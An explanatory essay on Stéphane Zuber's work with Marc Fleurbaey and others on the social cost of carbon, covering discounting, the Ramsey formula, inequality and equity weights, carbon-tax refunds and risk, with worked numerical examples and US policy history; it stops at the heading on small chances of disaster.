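# Stéphane Zuber on valuing inequality, risk and population in the social cost of carbon

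## What the social cost of carbon measures, and three views of the ethics in it

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present value, in money, of all the harm caused by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide today. The harm runs over centuries and includes lost harvests, flooded property, illness, early death and damage to ecosystems. Economists call the cost "social" to distinguish it from the private cost, such as what a driver pays for petrol. Other people, many of them not yet born, bear the harm from the driver's emissions. A government can set a carbon tax equal to the SCC, or use it to fix the cap in a permit-trading scheme or to weigh the climate benefit of a rule on power plants against the cost to industry. A higher SCC justifies stricter policy.

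Estimates of the social cost of carbon have ranged from a few dollars a ton to several hundred. Climate science and growth forecasts explain some of that spread, and ethics explains much of the rest. Writers outside philosophy share this view. In *How Should We Value the Future?*, an article in the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, Kemp and Van Doren (2025) treat ethics as equal to science and economics in determining the figure.

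Stéphane Zuber is a French economist who works on fairness between generations. According to his curriculum vitae (Zuber, 2025), he is research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, head of the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne, and associate professor at the Paris School of Economics. His fullest joint statement on the social cost of carbon is a paper with seven co-authors in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. Its first author is Marc Fleurbaey, with whom he has written more than a dozen articles. In that paper, *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues (2018) argue that the long dispute over how to discount the future is too narrow, because inequality, risk and population size affect the figure just as much.

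### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a dollar figure

To rank policies, an economist needs a social welfare function, a formula that combines the well-being of everyone, now and later, into one value. One more ton of carbon dioxide lowers that value by M. Cutting people's consumption today by one dollar lowers it by m. The SCC is M/m, the number of one-dollar cuts today that would do as much harm as the ton. For example, if the ton lowers welfare by 60 units and the one-dollar cut lowers it by 2, the SCC is $30. The SCC depends heavily on the shape of the welfare function but not on its scale, because the units cancel.

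Economists usually find M with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins a simple economy to a simple climate. Production emits carbon, carbon warms the planet, and warming cuts into later production and consumption. The analyst compares a run of the model with a second run that has slightly higher emissions today. Fleurbaey and colleagues break the work into four steps:

1. Project what the extra ton does to the climate at every future date.
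2. Work out the physical consequences for the environment, for production, and for goods that no market prices.
3. Put a money value on those consequences.
4. Convert the future money into a present value.

Projecting warming and its physical consequences is an empirical task, but pricing and discounting those consequences requires ethical judgment. A lost harvest has a market price, but a human life or a vanished species does not, so modellers usually use what people would pay to preserve it. Under this method, a species counts only to the extent that people care about it. Someone who thinks species matter in their own right will calculate a higher SCC from the same physical projections. The standard figure also leaves out the lung disease caused by soot from burning fuel, although the same cut in fuel use would prevent both that disease and the climate damage.

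### The welfare function and the discount rate

Most integrated assessment models use what economists call a discounted utilitarian function:

W = Σₜ [1 / (1 + ρ)ᵗ] × Σᵢ u(cᵢ)

Here t counts time periods, often decades, with one generation in each. Person i's consumption is cᵢ, in which modellers include the money value of health and other non-market goods. The function u turns consumption into utility. The time discount rate, ρ, is the part of discounting that gives future well-being less weight only because it comes later. In the literature it ranges from 0.1% to 1.5% a year.

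The function u flattens as consumption rises, so each further dollar adds less than the one before. In its usual form, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption and η is inequality aversion, which measures how strongly the function favours a dollar for a poorer person over a dollar for a richer one. If one person consumes half as much as another, an extra dollar for them is worth twice as much when η is 1 and four times as much when η is 2. One can read the flattening as a fact about people, that money does less for the rich, or as a moral priority for the poor. So although the formula is called utilitarian, prioritarians, who hold that benefits to the worse off matter more, can use it too.

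The social discount rate comes from this function. It is the yearly rate at which the value of a future dollar falls relative to a dollar today. At 1% a year, a dollar in 100 years is worth 1/(1.01)¹⁰⁰, or 37 cents. Small changes in the rate compound, so moving from 3% to 4% cuts the value of a dollar ten years away by about 10% and the value of a dollar seventy years away by about half. Much of the harm from a ton emitted now will occur more than seventy years from now.

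Two things make the future dollar worth less. Its owner lives later, which brings in the factor (1 + ρ)^(−t). Its owner is also probably richer. If consumption grows at a rate g, it will be (1 + g)ᵗ times as high after t years, and an extra dollar will then be worth (1 + g)^(−ηt) as much. Multiply the two factors and, for small rates, the dollar loses value at roughly ρ + ηg a year. This is the Ramsey formula:

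social discount rate = time discount rate + growth rate × inequality aversion

If growth is 2% and η is 1.5, for example, a time discount rate of 0.1% gives a social discount rate of 3.1%, and a dollar of damage in a century counts for nearly 5 cents. A time discount rate of 1.5% gives a social discount rate of 4.5%, and the same dollar counts for just over 1 cent. The social discount rate can also be negative. If catastrophe is likely to leave future people poorer than people today, growth is negative, and a dollar for them can be worth more than a dollar now.

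Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving gave the formula its name, firmly opposed discounting well-being just because it comes later. Economists did it anyway, partly for convenience. The sum of well-being over an endless future is infinite unless the later terms shrink, and a constant yearly discount is a simple way to shrink them.

### Markets or ethics

William Nordhaus, the American economist who built the DICE model, takes the social discount rate from market interest rates, because market returns measure what a dollar spent on cutting emissions could have earned elsewhere. If ordinary investment returns more than climate policy, a society that invests and passes on the proceeds leaves its descendants better off. His approach also avoids a problem in models of optimal saving, where a time discount rate of zero can require people now alive to make far larger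 sacrifices than they choose to make. Nordhaus therefore estimates η from people's behavior, then sets ρ so that the Ramsey formula gives the market rate. He put the SCC at about $8 a ton in 2008 and had raised it to $31 by 2017, after refining the model's description of the economy.

Nicholas Stern, the British economist who led a review of climate economics for the UK Treasury in 2006, starts from future people, who cannot take part in today's markets. He holds that their well-being matters as much as anyone's and should be discounted only for the chance that they will never live, since a meteor or a pandemic could end the species. Stern set this hazard rate, the yearly probability of extinction, at 0.1%, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. Someone living 100 years from now therefore gets about 90% of the weight of someone living today. At a time discount rate of 1.5%, that person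 would get 23%. Stern's estimate of the SCC was about $85.

The two economists made comparable assumptions about the climate and the damage from climate change, so most of the tenfold gap between $8 and $85 comes from their ethical assumptions, especially about discounting.

One problem with Nordhaus's method is deciding which market rate to use. Shares return 5–6% a year, but part of that is a reward for bearing risk, not for waiting. Safe government bonds return much less, and using their rate would bring the result closer to Stern's. The argument from better investments also works only if someone makes those investments and leaves the proceeds to the people whom climate change will hurt, and no institution ensures this. Moreover, market rates reflect the preferences of investors, who plan for themselves and their children. Those preferences are a fair guide for a bridge whose users will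 also pay for it, but a poor guide for trade-offs with people four generations away. Economists call the market approach "descriptive" and Stern's "prescriptive", but Fleurbaey and colleagues reject the labels because basing public policy on investors' impatience is itself an ethical choice.

The best ethical defence of a present bias came from the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1999 that people are permitted to give extra weight to themselves and their own projects. That may well be true of a person deciding how much to give away, but it is less clear that it applies to a formula whose purpose is to rank outcomes for everyone.

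Stern's position has problems too. The 0.1% is an assumption, and perhaps a pessimistic one, though using it instead of zero makes little difference over the few centuries an SCC calculation covers. It is also odd to include the risk of extinction in a model that otherwise treats the future as certain, and to keep that risk fixed however hot the planet becomes. But these problems are more about modelling than principle, and Stern still has the stronger argument on the time discount rate itself.

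### The case that the quarrel is too narrow

Like Stern, Zuber and his co-authors would allow no time discount across generations beyond the risk of extinction. But they argue that settling the rate leaves most of the ethical questions unaddressed. The simplest models treat everyone in a generation as equally rich, and they barely address how a society should face uncertain disasters or whether it matters how many people live. Fleurbaey, Zuber and their colleagues think these omissions may affect climate policy more than the usual dispute over discounting does. They cite model runs, by several of the co-authors without Zuber, in which the optimal carbon tax ranges from very low to very high depending on who bears the costs and who gets the benefits.

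In the other half of their thesis, they defend the SCC. They argue that current practice is too narrow but the method is not, because an economist can compute M/m for any welfare function that puts a value on outcomes. Those who dislike the discounted utilitarian function can replace it and keep the rest of the method. This seems right, but because the method works with almost any welfare function, it gives no grounds for choosing one. Two governments could apply it correctly and arrive at very different carbon taxes because they disagree about ethics.

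A survey of philosophers gives this view some indirect support. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, compared philosophers' views on long-term discounting with those of economists. As a group, the philosophers strongly supported a social discount rate of 2%, which most economists also back. When the researchers fed the experts' views into an updated version of DICE, they found support in both disciplines for climate policies in line with the United Nations targets. Yet the two groups differed over how to bring the ethics of future welfare into the evaluation. The Ramsey formula shows how people can agree on a rate but little else. With growth at 2%, someone who does not discount future well-being and sets η at 1 arrives at a rate of 2%, as does someone who discounts future well-being at 1% and sets η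 at 0.5. These two people would disagree sharply about what the rich owe the poor. The survey is therefore good evidence that 2% is a respectable rate, but it does not show that the ethical disagreement has been resolved.

Some philosophers would object to the whole exercise because the SCC belongs to a way of thinking in which morality means making some total as large as possible. Many people instead think of climate change in terms of rights and duties. On that view, if emissions flood someone's home, the victim has a complaint that no gain elsewhere cancels. The philosopher John Broome answers that states should pursue the general good, while individuals should avoid harming others, if need be by offsetting their emissions. Fleurbaey and colleagues find this split between states and individuals debatable and offer a more formal reply. They treat a right as a side constraint, a limit that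 no one may cross whatever the benefits. The calculation can include such a limit by making the social cost of crossing it larger than anything else in the welfare function.

Putting an overriding cost on rights violations works mathematically but is less helpful as a guide to climate policy. Every ton emitted adds some minute chance of violating someone's rights, so an overriding cost on that chance would rule out all emissions, and the social cost of carbon would no longer be a price at which anyone could trade.

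Zuber and his co-authors also acknowledge a case that a single SCC cannot capture. If justice forbids each person to emit more than a certain amount, someone who exceeds the limit acts unjustly even if the world's total emissions are low. The wrong then depends on who emitted the ton, so each emitter would need a separate SCC. This is a large concession, because many accounts of climate justice take this form, with fair shares for persons or countries. It limits the SCC to public decisions about overall good, which is the role they claim for it.

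In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Kelleher (2025), a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examines the concept's foundations and limits. According to his publisher, he finds four distinct concepts under the one name, each with its own task in climate economics. If so, an estimate made for one task may be wrong for another. Kelleher agrees with Zuber and his co-authors on the basic structure. *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, also by Kelleher, ties both the SCC and discounting to a value function that ranks whole possible histories of the world from better to worse.

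They disagree about which function to use. In a short account of his book, which Zeringue (2025) published as *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social Cost of Carbon"*, Kelleher recommends a theorem by John Harsanyi as the proper foundation for climate economics. The theorem derives a broadly utilitarian function from a few axioms about rational choice under risk. Fleurbaey and colleagues regard Harsanyi's framework as too rigid, because it makes caution about risk and concern for equality the same thing.

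### The official American figure

The dollar amounts in the Stern–Nordhaus dispute are now out of date. The last official US estimate is in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which puts the harm from a ton emitted in 2020 at $190 with a discount rate of 2%, $120 with 2.5%, and $340 with 1.5%. The value rises for later emissions. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, a table of the agency's results, gives $210 for a ton emitted in 2025.

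The EPA's analysts based their discount rates on observed market interest rates and chose the terms of the Ramsey formula to match. This is close to Nordhaus's procedure, but the resulting figure is more than double Stern's $85. The comparison is rough because the damage estimates and the value of the dollar had both changed. Still, basing the discount rate on markets rather than ethics no longer guarantees a low figure. The agency also included risk aversion in the calculation, so the complaint that usual practice neglects risk is somewhat weaker than it was in 2018.

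Earlier American figures depended on a different ethical question, that of whose harm counts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the EPA under the first Trump administration used models similar to those of the Obama years but counted only harm within the United States, and discounted at 3% and 7%. Its estimates in a 2019 rule on power plants ranged from $1 to $8.

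No uniform federal figure now exists. President Trump's Executive Order 14154 of 20 January 2025 disbanded the interagency group responsible for the government's common estimates and withdrew its work. That May, Clark (2025), the White House's acting head of regulatory review, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to analyse greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and even then to do the minimum. Where appeals courts require agencies to quantify emissions, he told them not to put a dollar value on the harm. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported the guidance as the revocation of the $190 figure.

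Clark's reason was uncertainty, including about future growth, future population and the right discount rate. Forecasters may get growth and population wrong, but the discount rate is partly a moral choice that no amount of data will settle. Leaving climate harm out of a cost-benefit analysis doesn't avoid that choice, because doing so values the harm at zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent a fuel-economy rule back to the Department of Transportation for this reason. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely but held that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero".

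The EPA has worked without a figure for the social cost of carbon in 2026. That year it rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for many federal limits on greenhouse gases, and the vehicle standards based on it. Economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, note in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that the agency ignored the standards' effect on climate change when it argued for repeal. The agency has since repealed most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants, effective 16 November 2026. It estimates that this will save $160 billion, according to *Environmental Protection Agency*, a report to Congress by the GAO, the federal audit office. Opponents have sued over the endangerment repeal, and lawyers at Davis Polk expect the case to reach the Supreme Court.

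## Inequality: who pays for climate policy and who is harmed

The Ramsey formula gives a future dollar less value when its owner will be richer than people are today. In 1995 the American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the same principle should apply among people alive at the same time, so a dollar should count for less when it goes to a rich person than to a poor one. Yet most integrated assessment models assume that everyone in a generation, or everyone in a large region, has the same consumption. Economists who defend this assumption think inequality within a generation should be addressed through taxes and aid, not climate policy. Zuber and his co-authors think the assumption distorts the SCC.

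### Inequality inside the discount rate

One way to bring inequality into the Ramsey formula uses the equally distributed equivalent. This is the consumption level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution:

equivalent = [average of cᵢ^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)), for any η other than 1

If one person consumes $10,000 a year and another $40,000, their mean consumption is $25,000. With inequality aversion (η) of 2, this distribution is as good as both consuming $16,000, or 64% of the mean. With η at 1, the equivalent is $20,000, or 80%. Many common inequality indices are based on how far this equivalent falls below the mean, here 36% or 20%, so measured inequality depends partly on the ethical choice of η.

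Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest replacing the growth of average consumption in the Ramsey formula with the growth of its equally distributed equivalent. If the inequality index rises from 35% to 40% over 50 years, the equivalent falls from 65% to 60% of mean income, which lowers its annual growth by about 0.16 percentage points. With η at 2, the social discount rate drops by about 0.3 points, so a dollar of harm 50 years from now would count for about 17% more. Their shortcut gives a drop of 0.2 points because it treats the 5-point fall as a share of mean income rather than of the equivalent.

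This correction is modest, and it disappears if inequality stays constant, because the equivalent then grows as fast as the mean. The method also values a future dollar as if it belonged to someone living exactly at the equivalent level. In reality, climate damage and the cost of preventing it both fall on particular people, rich and poor.

### Negative discount rates

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, start from those particular people. They define a discount rate between one person who pays today and one who benefits after t years. It is the return at which the transfer leaves social welfare unchanged:

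rate = (1/t) × ln(value of a dollar to the payer / value of a dollar to the beneficiary)

Suppose η is 2, there is no time discounting, and the benefit arrives in 50 years. If the payer consumes $40,000 and the beneficiary $10,000, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to the beneficiary. A project that takes a dollar from the payer is then worthwhile if it gives the beneficiary at least 6.25 cents, so the discount rate is about −5.5% a year, compounded continuously. If the roles are reversed, the project must deliver at least $16 for each dollar, a rate of about +5.5%. Applying one discount rate to every public investment, as is usual, ignores this difference of 11 percentage points.

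The same paper splits the discount rate for a whole project into three parts. Growth in average consumption raises the rate, and so does a fall in inequality between now and when the benefits arrive. The rate is lower if the future poor receive a larger share of the project's benefits than today's poor bear of its costs. Only this last part depends on how governments design the policy.

In *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* (2013), Fleurbaey and Zuber apply this approach to the climate. They were answering two American law professors, Eric Posner and David Weisbach, who wanted to discount climate benefits at the market rate of return. Fleurbaey and Zuber give two reasons why the right rate may be below zero. First, growth is uncertain, and climate policy brings the most benefit in the bad scenarios, where people are poorer. Second, the poorest populations may also be the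 most vulnerable to climate change. In the working-paper version, Fleurbaey and Zuber had gone further and called a negative rate "likely".

The more cautious wording is better. The discount rate on a transfer from rich to poor is negative only while the beneficiary is poorer than the payer. If the consumption of the $10,000 household grows at 2% a year, its descendants will reach the payer's $40,000 in 70 years, after which the rate turns positive. Much of the harm from a ton emitted today comes later than that, so a negative rate for distant damage is justified only if some people largely miss out on growth.

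Fleurbaey and Zuber have a mathematical reason for concentrating on the worst-off. Suppose a project's benefits arrive in 200 years, with half going to people who grow richer quickly, discounted at 4% a year, and half to people who grow richer more slowly, discounted at 1%. A dollar for the first group is worth 0.04 cents today, and a dollar for the second is worth nearly 14 cents. The rate for the whole project is about 1.3%, well below the 2.5% average of the two rates. Over longer periods, the project's rate approaches the one for a transfer from the worst-off now to the worst-off then, provided that every future person gets at least some minimum share of the benefits. Their earlier article in French, *Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (2012), illustrates this with a simulation in RICE, the version of Nordhaus's model that divides the world into regions.

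A discount rate that changes with the payer, the beneficiary and the state of the world is no longer much like an interest rate. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, a philosophical article from 2017, goes further. It grants that discount rates are partly an attempt to capture real ethical considerations, but concludes that they approximate those considerations too poorly to be useful for climate policy. This is a strong objection to a single official rate. It is weaker against Fleurbaey and Zuber, who derive each rate from the welfare function without approximation. But the ethical judgments are then all in the welfare function, so an analyst could skip the rates and compare welfare directly.

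### Carbon prices when the poor bear the damage

Whether the poor will miss out on growth depends partly on climate damage. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015), which Fleurbaey co-wrote without Zuber, examines this using a model called NICE. NICE splits the population of each of the 12 regions in the RICE model into five income groups, using World Bank data. Regional averages conceal much of the world's inequality. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is 0.55 across the regions and 0.65 across the income groups.

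The new element is the income elasticity of damage, a number that determines how a region's losses fall on rich and poor without changing the total. The authors illustrate it with two equally large groups, one earning $4,000 a head and the other $40,000, that together lose 5% of their income, or $2,200 for each pair of people:

| Elasticity | Loss to the $4,000 earner | Loss to the $40,000 earner |
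|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional to income) | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) |
| 0 (equal in dollars) | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) |
| −1 (inversely proportional) | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) |

Dennig and colleagues kept Nordhaus's ethical settings, a time discount rate of 1.5% and η of 2, and varied how damage was distributed between rich and poor within regions. When damage was proportional to income, the optimal carbon price was almost the same as in a model with no inequality inside regions. When everyone lost the same number of dollars, the price was much higher. When losses were inversely proportional to income, it roughly matched the price that RICE gives with Stern's settings.

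When climate damage is inversely proportional to income and there is no climate policy, living standards eventually collapse for the poorest fifth in China and in Europe, even though average consumption keeps growing. The consumption of Africa's poorest fifth does not grow even under the policy that is optimal in RICE. With this damage and no policy, living standards start to fall before the 22nd century, while any decline in the model's other cases starts only in that century. Fleurbaey told Princeton SPIA, in *More Aggressive Climate Policies Are Needed to Save the Future Poor* (2015), "We need to stop thinking that future generations will be uniformly rich."

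The weight this result deserves depends on the elasticity, and there was little evidence on its value. Several studies suggested that the poor would lose a larger share of their income than the rich, which puts the elasticity below 1. One of the few numerical estimates, for tropical storms, was 0.4. An elasticity of −1 may fit deaths and illness, but it is extreme for damage as a whole, and the match with Stern requires it. The model also holds each region's income shares constant for centuries, apart from the effects of climate change. If poor countries become more equal as they grow, the results move back towards those of RICE.

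*The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* (Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, 2017), a second paper without Zuber, also varied who pays for cutting emissions, to test a conjecture of Schelling's. In the Ramsey formula, more inequality aversion means a higher discount rate and a lower carbon price, because climate policy takes from a poorer present generation to help richer future ones. Schelling suspected that this might reverse once a model included inequality within generations, since those who pay would mostly be rich people today and those who benefit would mostly be descendants of today's poor.

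The reversal occurs only under certain conditions. When η is zero, a dollar counts the same for everyone, so it doesn't matter who bears the costs and damage, and the optimal price for 2015 was $233 per ton of carbon, or about $64 per ton of carbon dioxide. With a time discount rate of 2%, raising η increased the price when the poor bore most of the damage or the rich paid most of the cost of cutting emissions. It lowered the price when damage was proportional to income, or when rich and poor paid equal dollar amounts for the cuts.

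With no time discounting, the reversal did not occur in any of these cases. The optimal carbon price was already high enough to prevent the worst damage, and giving the poor more weight mainly protected today's poor from the cost. This is awkward for Zuber and his co-authors, who reject time discounting except for the risk of extinction. On their view, these runs suggest that stronger aversion to inequality would lower the carbon price, though from a high starting point.

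Budolfson and colleagues also tried damage functions in which warming of 6°C, or even 4°C, destroys half the world's output. For values of η above 1, these functions changed the optimal carbon price less than changing who bore the costs and damage did. When the poor bore most of the damage, adding a catastrophe hardly changed the price, because the optimal policy already kept temperatures below the level at which catastrophe begins. This result assumes that governments follow the optimal policy, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if they do much less.

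### Is redistribution a separate task?

Defenders of the simpler models reply that a single carbon price everywhere lets the world reach any given target at the lowest total cost, because emitters make the cheapest cuts first. For example, a cut that costs $20 a ton in a poor country happens before one that costs $100 a ton in a rich country. They add that if the result is unfair to the poor, the rich can compensate them out of the savings. On this view, a carbon tax should correct the harm from carbon, and income taxes and aid should deal with inequality.

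The argument works if the compensation happens. If it does not, the $20 comes from people who may have a tenth of the income of those in the rich country. With η at 1, their $20 counts as much as $200 would for the rich, so the cut that costs less money reduces welfare more. Economists call this a second-best problem. When a society leaves one flaw uncorrected, the ideal remedy for another may no longer be the best available. The same result follows from the SCC formula, M/m. A ton does the same harm, M, wherever someone emits it, but the welfare lost by giving up a dollar, m, is ten times as high in the poor country. Without transfers, the right carbon price there is a tenth of the price in the rich country.

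Fleurbaey and colleagues concede that direct transfers from rich to poor would be more effective than carbon taxes that differ between countries. But they argue that such transfers are politically difficult, and that insisting on a uniform price provokes predictable opposition from poor countries. In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, another study without Zuber, Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021) used two leading climate-economy models to compare allocating emissions to maximise total well-being with allocating them to minimise cost. Maximising well-being gave better results for human development and equity. Because climate policy then did less harm to development, the optimum included more of it, which also lowered peak temperature.

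Dennig and colleagues asked how much redistribution it would take to make inequality safe to ignore. They assumed that everyone in a region loses the same number of dollars, and added a flat consumption tax whose revenue each region shared equally among its residents. Bringing the carbon price down to the level in RICE took a 65% tax, even on the generous assumption that the tax did not discourage work. Transfers from the four richest regions to the other eight, however large, could not lower the price that far. No government is about to adopt a 65% tax like this, so the reply that inequality can be left to separate policies assumes redistribution that does not exist.

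Some modellers build the separation into the welfare function with Negishi weights, which multiply each region's utility by the inverse of the value of an extra dollar there. If a dollar is worth 100 times as much in a poor region as in a rich one, the rich region's utility gets 100 times the weight, and a dollar counts the same in both. The existing distribution of income then looks optimal, however unequal it is. The weights have a practical purpose, since without them the climate policy that maximises welfare in the regional model would include equalising consumption across the world.

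Dennig and colleagues avoid that outcome more simply by forbidding transfers between regions in the model. They also keep a uniform carbon price, as the most likely basis for an international agreement. This removes the practical reason for using Negishi weights, which have a serious fault because they make it irrelevant whether damage falls on a rich region or a poor one. Models with these weights still discount future harm on the assumption that future people will be richer. They therefore take account of inequality between generations but not between regions, and it is hard to see what principle would justify the difference.

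### Equity weights and the price of a life

Anthoff and Emmerling (2016) point out that a single SCC estimate adds up harm to societies at very different stages of development. Equity weights, which do the opposite of Negishi weights, multiply each loss by a factor that is larger for poorer victims. With η at 1, a dollar lost by someone on $4,000 counts as much as ten dollars lost by someone on $40,000. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that early studies differed on how equity weights affect the SCC, while a 2009 study by Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found that they could raise it significantly.

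The analyst must also choose whose dollars to use as the unit. An extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to the $40,000 earner as to the $4,000 earner, so the same total harm comes to ten times as many dollars when measured in the richer person's dollars. A high equity-weighted SCC based on what a dollar is worth to an American is therefore the right price for an American emitter, but it would be wrong to charge a poor farmer that price.

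Weights matter most when the harm is death, since modellers price a life by willingness to pay and a poor person can pay less. If someone on $40,000 would give up $20,000 for another year of life and someone on $4,000 would give up $2,000, the unweighted method values the first person's year ten times as highly, even though both may want the extra year just as much. Willingness to pay depends on both how much people care about a long life, which arguably should count, and how much money they have, which should not. Multiplying each amount by the social value of a dollar to that person corrects for income. With η at 1, the two years in this example have equal value.

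Most models instead apply the average willingness to pay to everyone. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias, because it credits the poor with more than they could afford, but they consider it less rigorous than weighting. Using the average also leaves the poor's other damages, such as lost crops, unweighted.

### Giving the revenue back

The models so far assume that today's poor pay some of the cost of climate policy. In 2021 Zuber, Budolfson, Dennig and a dozen others dropped that assumption by changing NICE so that each region returned its carbon tax revenue to residents in equal payments. They used a review of earlier studies to estimate who pays the tax before any refund. It takes a larger share of income from the rich in poor countries, where the rich use most of the fuel, and a larger share from the poor in countries where output per person is above about $21,500.

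On a path that limits warming to 2°C, the poorest fifth in every region lost consumption in the coming decades without an equal refund, but gained immediately with one. With the refund, more than half the population gained in the near term in the United States, China and India, and the poorest 40% of Indians never lost during the run. The main runs made climate damage proportional to consumption, so these gains did not depend on assuming that damage hits the poor hardest.

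The refund shrinks as emissions approach zero, because there is less carbon to tax. Revenue peaked when the world had cut emissions by 55–75%. Later in the century, the poorest people in several regions were worse off than with no climate policy, because the payments had stopped and the benefits of a cooler climate were still small. The team found that the best policy overall was a steep early cut in emissions followed by a slow approach to zero, which keeps some revenue coming in.

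One of the team's own tests lends support to the view that climate policy and redistribution should be separate tasks. With climate damage set to zero, the best policy still cut emissions by 50–60%, purely to raise money for the poor. A tax set partly for that purpose reflects more than the harm from carbon, and a government that could redistribute in some other way would have no reason to tax carbon so heavily. The result is useful advice for a government with few ways to redistribute other than a carbon tax, but it would be misleading as an estimate of the SCC.

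The open questions listed in Newswise's *Climate action can lessen poverty and inequality worldwide*, a press release for the study, include what happens when regions charge different carbon taxes and how the tax affects households with the same income but different consumption. In April 2025, Zuber listed a paper in progress with Marie Young-Brun and others that compares different taxes with redistribution as ways to make global climate policy fair.

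### Distance in time and in space

All of these calculations use the same value of η for every kind of inequality. Schelling suggested that people may care less about others who are more distant from them, and that distance in time and in space need not count equally. Someone might worry more about a poor child abroad than about a great-great-grandchild, or the reverse. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Thomas Nagel have defended special duties of justice among citizens of the same state.

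Fleurbaey and colleagues argue that where and when people live should not change the value of their well-being, just as race and sex should not. They accept that institutions affect what a government can do for people in different places, but they add that people created national institutions, and an ethical assessment may find fault with them. Their position seems right for a figure meant to count harm to everyone, though a citizen who thinks a government owes more to its own people will want a different figure.

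In 2018 Zuber and his co-authors saw no formal difficulty in treating inequality within countries or generations differently from inequality between them. The analyst would compute welfare within each country or generation using one value of inequality aversion (η), then combine the results using another. But in *Unequal inequality aversion within and among countries and generations*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2024) showed that a social welfare function can express the view that inequality is worse within countries than between them only in a limited way, starting from countries that are alike in specific respects. In some relevant cases, the function must even have more inequality aversion between countries than within them, the reverse of what one would expect.

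This can happen when η is 2 within countries and 1 between them. Suppose two people each consume $10,000, one in a country whose equally distributed equivalent is $40,000 and the other in a country where it is $10,000. The two-step formula gives an extra dollar four times as much weight when it goes to the person in the richer country. By that measure, a wealthy donor in the poorer country would do more good by sending money to the poor of the richer country than by helping poor neighbours, a conclusion that anyone who wanted to put compatriots first would reject.

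## Risk: whether caution and concern for equality are the same thing

Most of the calculations so far use a single forecast, but nobody knows how strongly the climate will respond to more carbon, how much the damage will cost, or how rich people will be when it happens. How much these risks should change the SCC depends partly on how cautious society ought to be. Analysts who use the standard welfare function can't choose this level of caution separately, because η sets both inequality aversion and risk aversion.

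### One curve for two attitudes

The certainty equivalent of a risky prospect is the sure consumption level that is as good as the prospect. For an equal chance of consuming $10,000 or $40,000, it is $16,000 if η is 2 and $20,000 if η is 1. In a society of two people, where one consumes $10,000 and the other $40,000, the equally distributed equivalents are the same, because the calculation differs only in averaging over people instead of possible outcomes.

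The usual justification is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person ranks prospects by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible utilities, and society ranks them by expected social utility. Suppose also that society prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone does (the Pareto principle). Harsanyi proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The more a person dislikes risk, the faster their utility curve flattens as they get richer, and the same flattening determines how much social utility rises when a dollar moves from rich to poor.

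Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, think Harsanyi exposed a conflict between rationality, respect for people's preferences, and equity, although he thought he had vindicated utilitarianism. If two people have the same income but different attitudes to risk, their utility curves usually have different slopes, so giving more to the one with the steeper curve and less to the other raises total utility. This problem disappears if everyone has the same curve, but a population that doesn't mind risk must then accept more inequality.

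One defence of linking caution to concern for equality is that inequality is a risk to someone who does not yet know which member of society they will be. But this turns a question about what the rich owe the poor into one about self-interest, and it's hard to see why people's choice of insurance policies should settle it. Some philosophers, such as Wlodek Rabinowicz, think society should be more cautious than its members are. Fleurbaey and colleagues call this paternalistic.

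### Precaution and insurance

Risk changes the SCC even if one keeps Harsanyi's function. Replacing expected future consumption with its certainty equivalent produces what Fleurbaey and colleagues call the precautionary effect. Suppose people consume $20,000 today and, in 50 years, will consume either $60,000 or $20,000 with equal probability. Expected consumption is $40,000, so growth is 1.4% a year and, with η at 2 and no time discounting, the social discount rate is 2.8%. The certainty equivalent is $30,000, which lowers growth to 0.8% and the discount rate to 1.6%, and raises the present value of a future dollar from 25 cents to 44 cents.

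The shortcut treats the future dollar as if it went to someone consuming exactly $30,000. Valuing it separately in each future gives 11 cents if people have become rich and a full dollar if they have not, an average of 56 cents.

The insurance effect comes from the gap between 11 cents and a dollar. A climate policy that prevents $2 of damage in only one of the two futures saves an expected $1. That saving is worth 11 cents today if the damage would have struck in the rich future, and a dollar if it would have struck in the poor one.

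Economists disagree about whether climate damage is likely to be greater if people turn out to be rich or poor. Nordhaus expects it to be greater if they are rich, because a richer economy emits more and has more buildings and roads in the path of storms. That raises the discount rate and lowers the SCC. The economists Sandsmark and Vennemo argue the opposite, because severe climate damage itself holds back growth. Both mechanisms probably operate. The first matters more if the main unknown is how fast technology improves, and the second if it is how badly warming hurts the economy. Fleurbaey and colleagues treat the question as open, although one of Fleurbaey and Zuber's arguments for a negative discount rate assumes that climate policy helps most when people are poor.

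### Small chances of disaster

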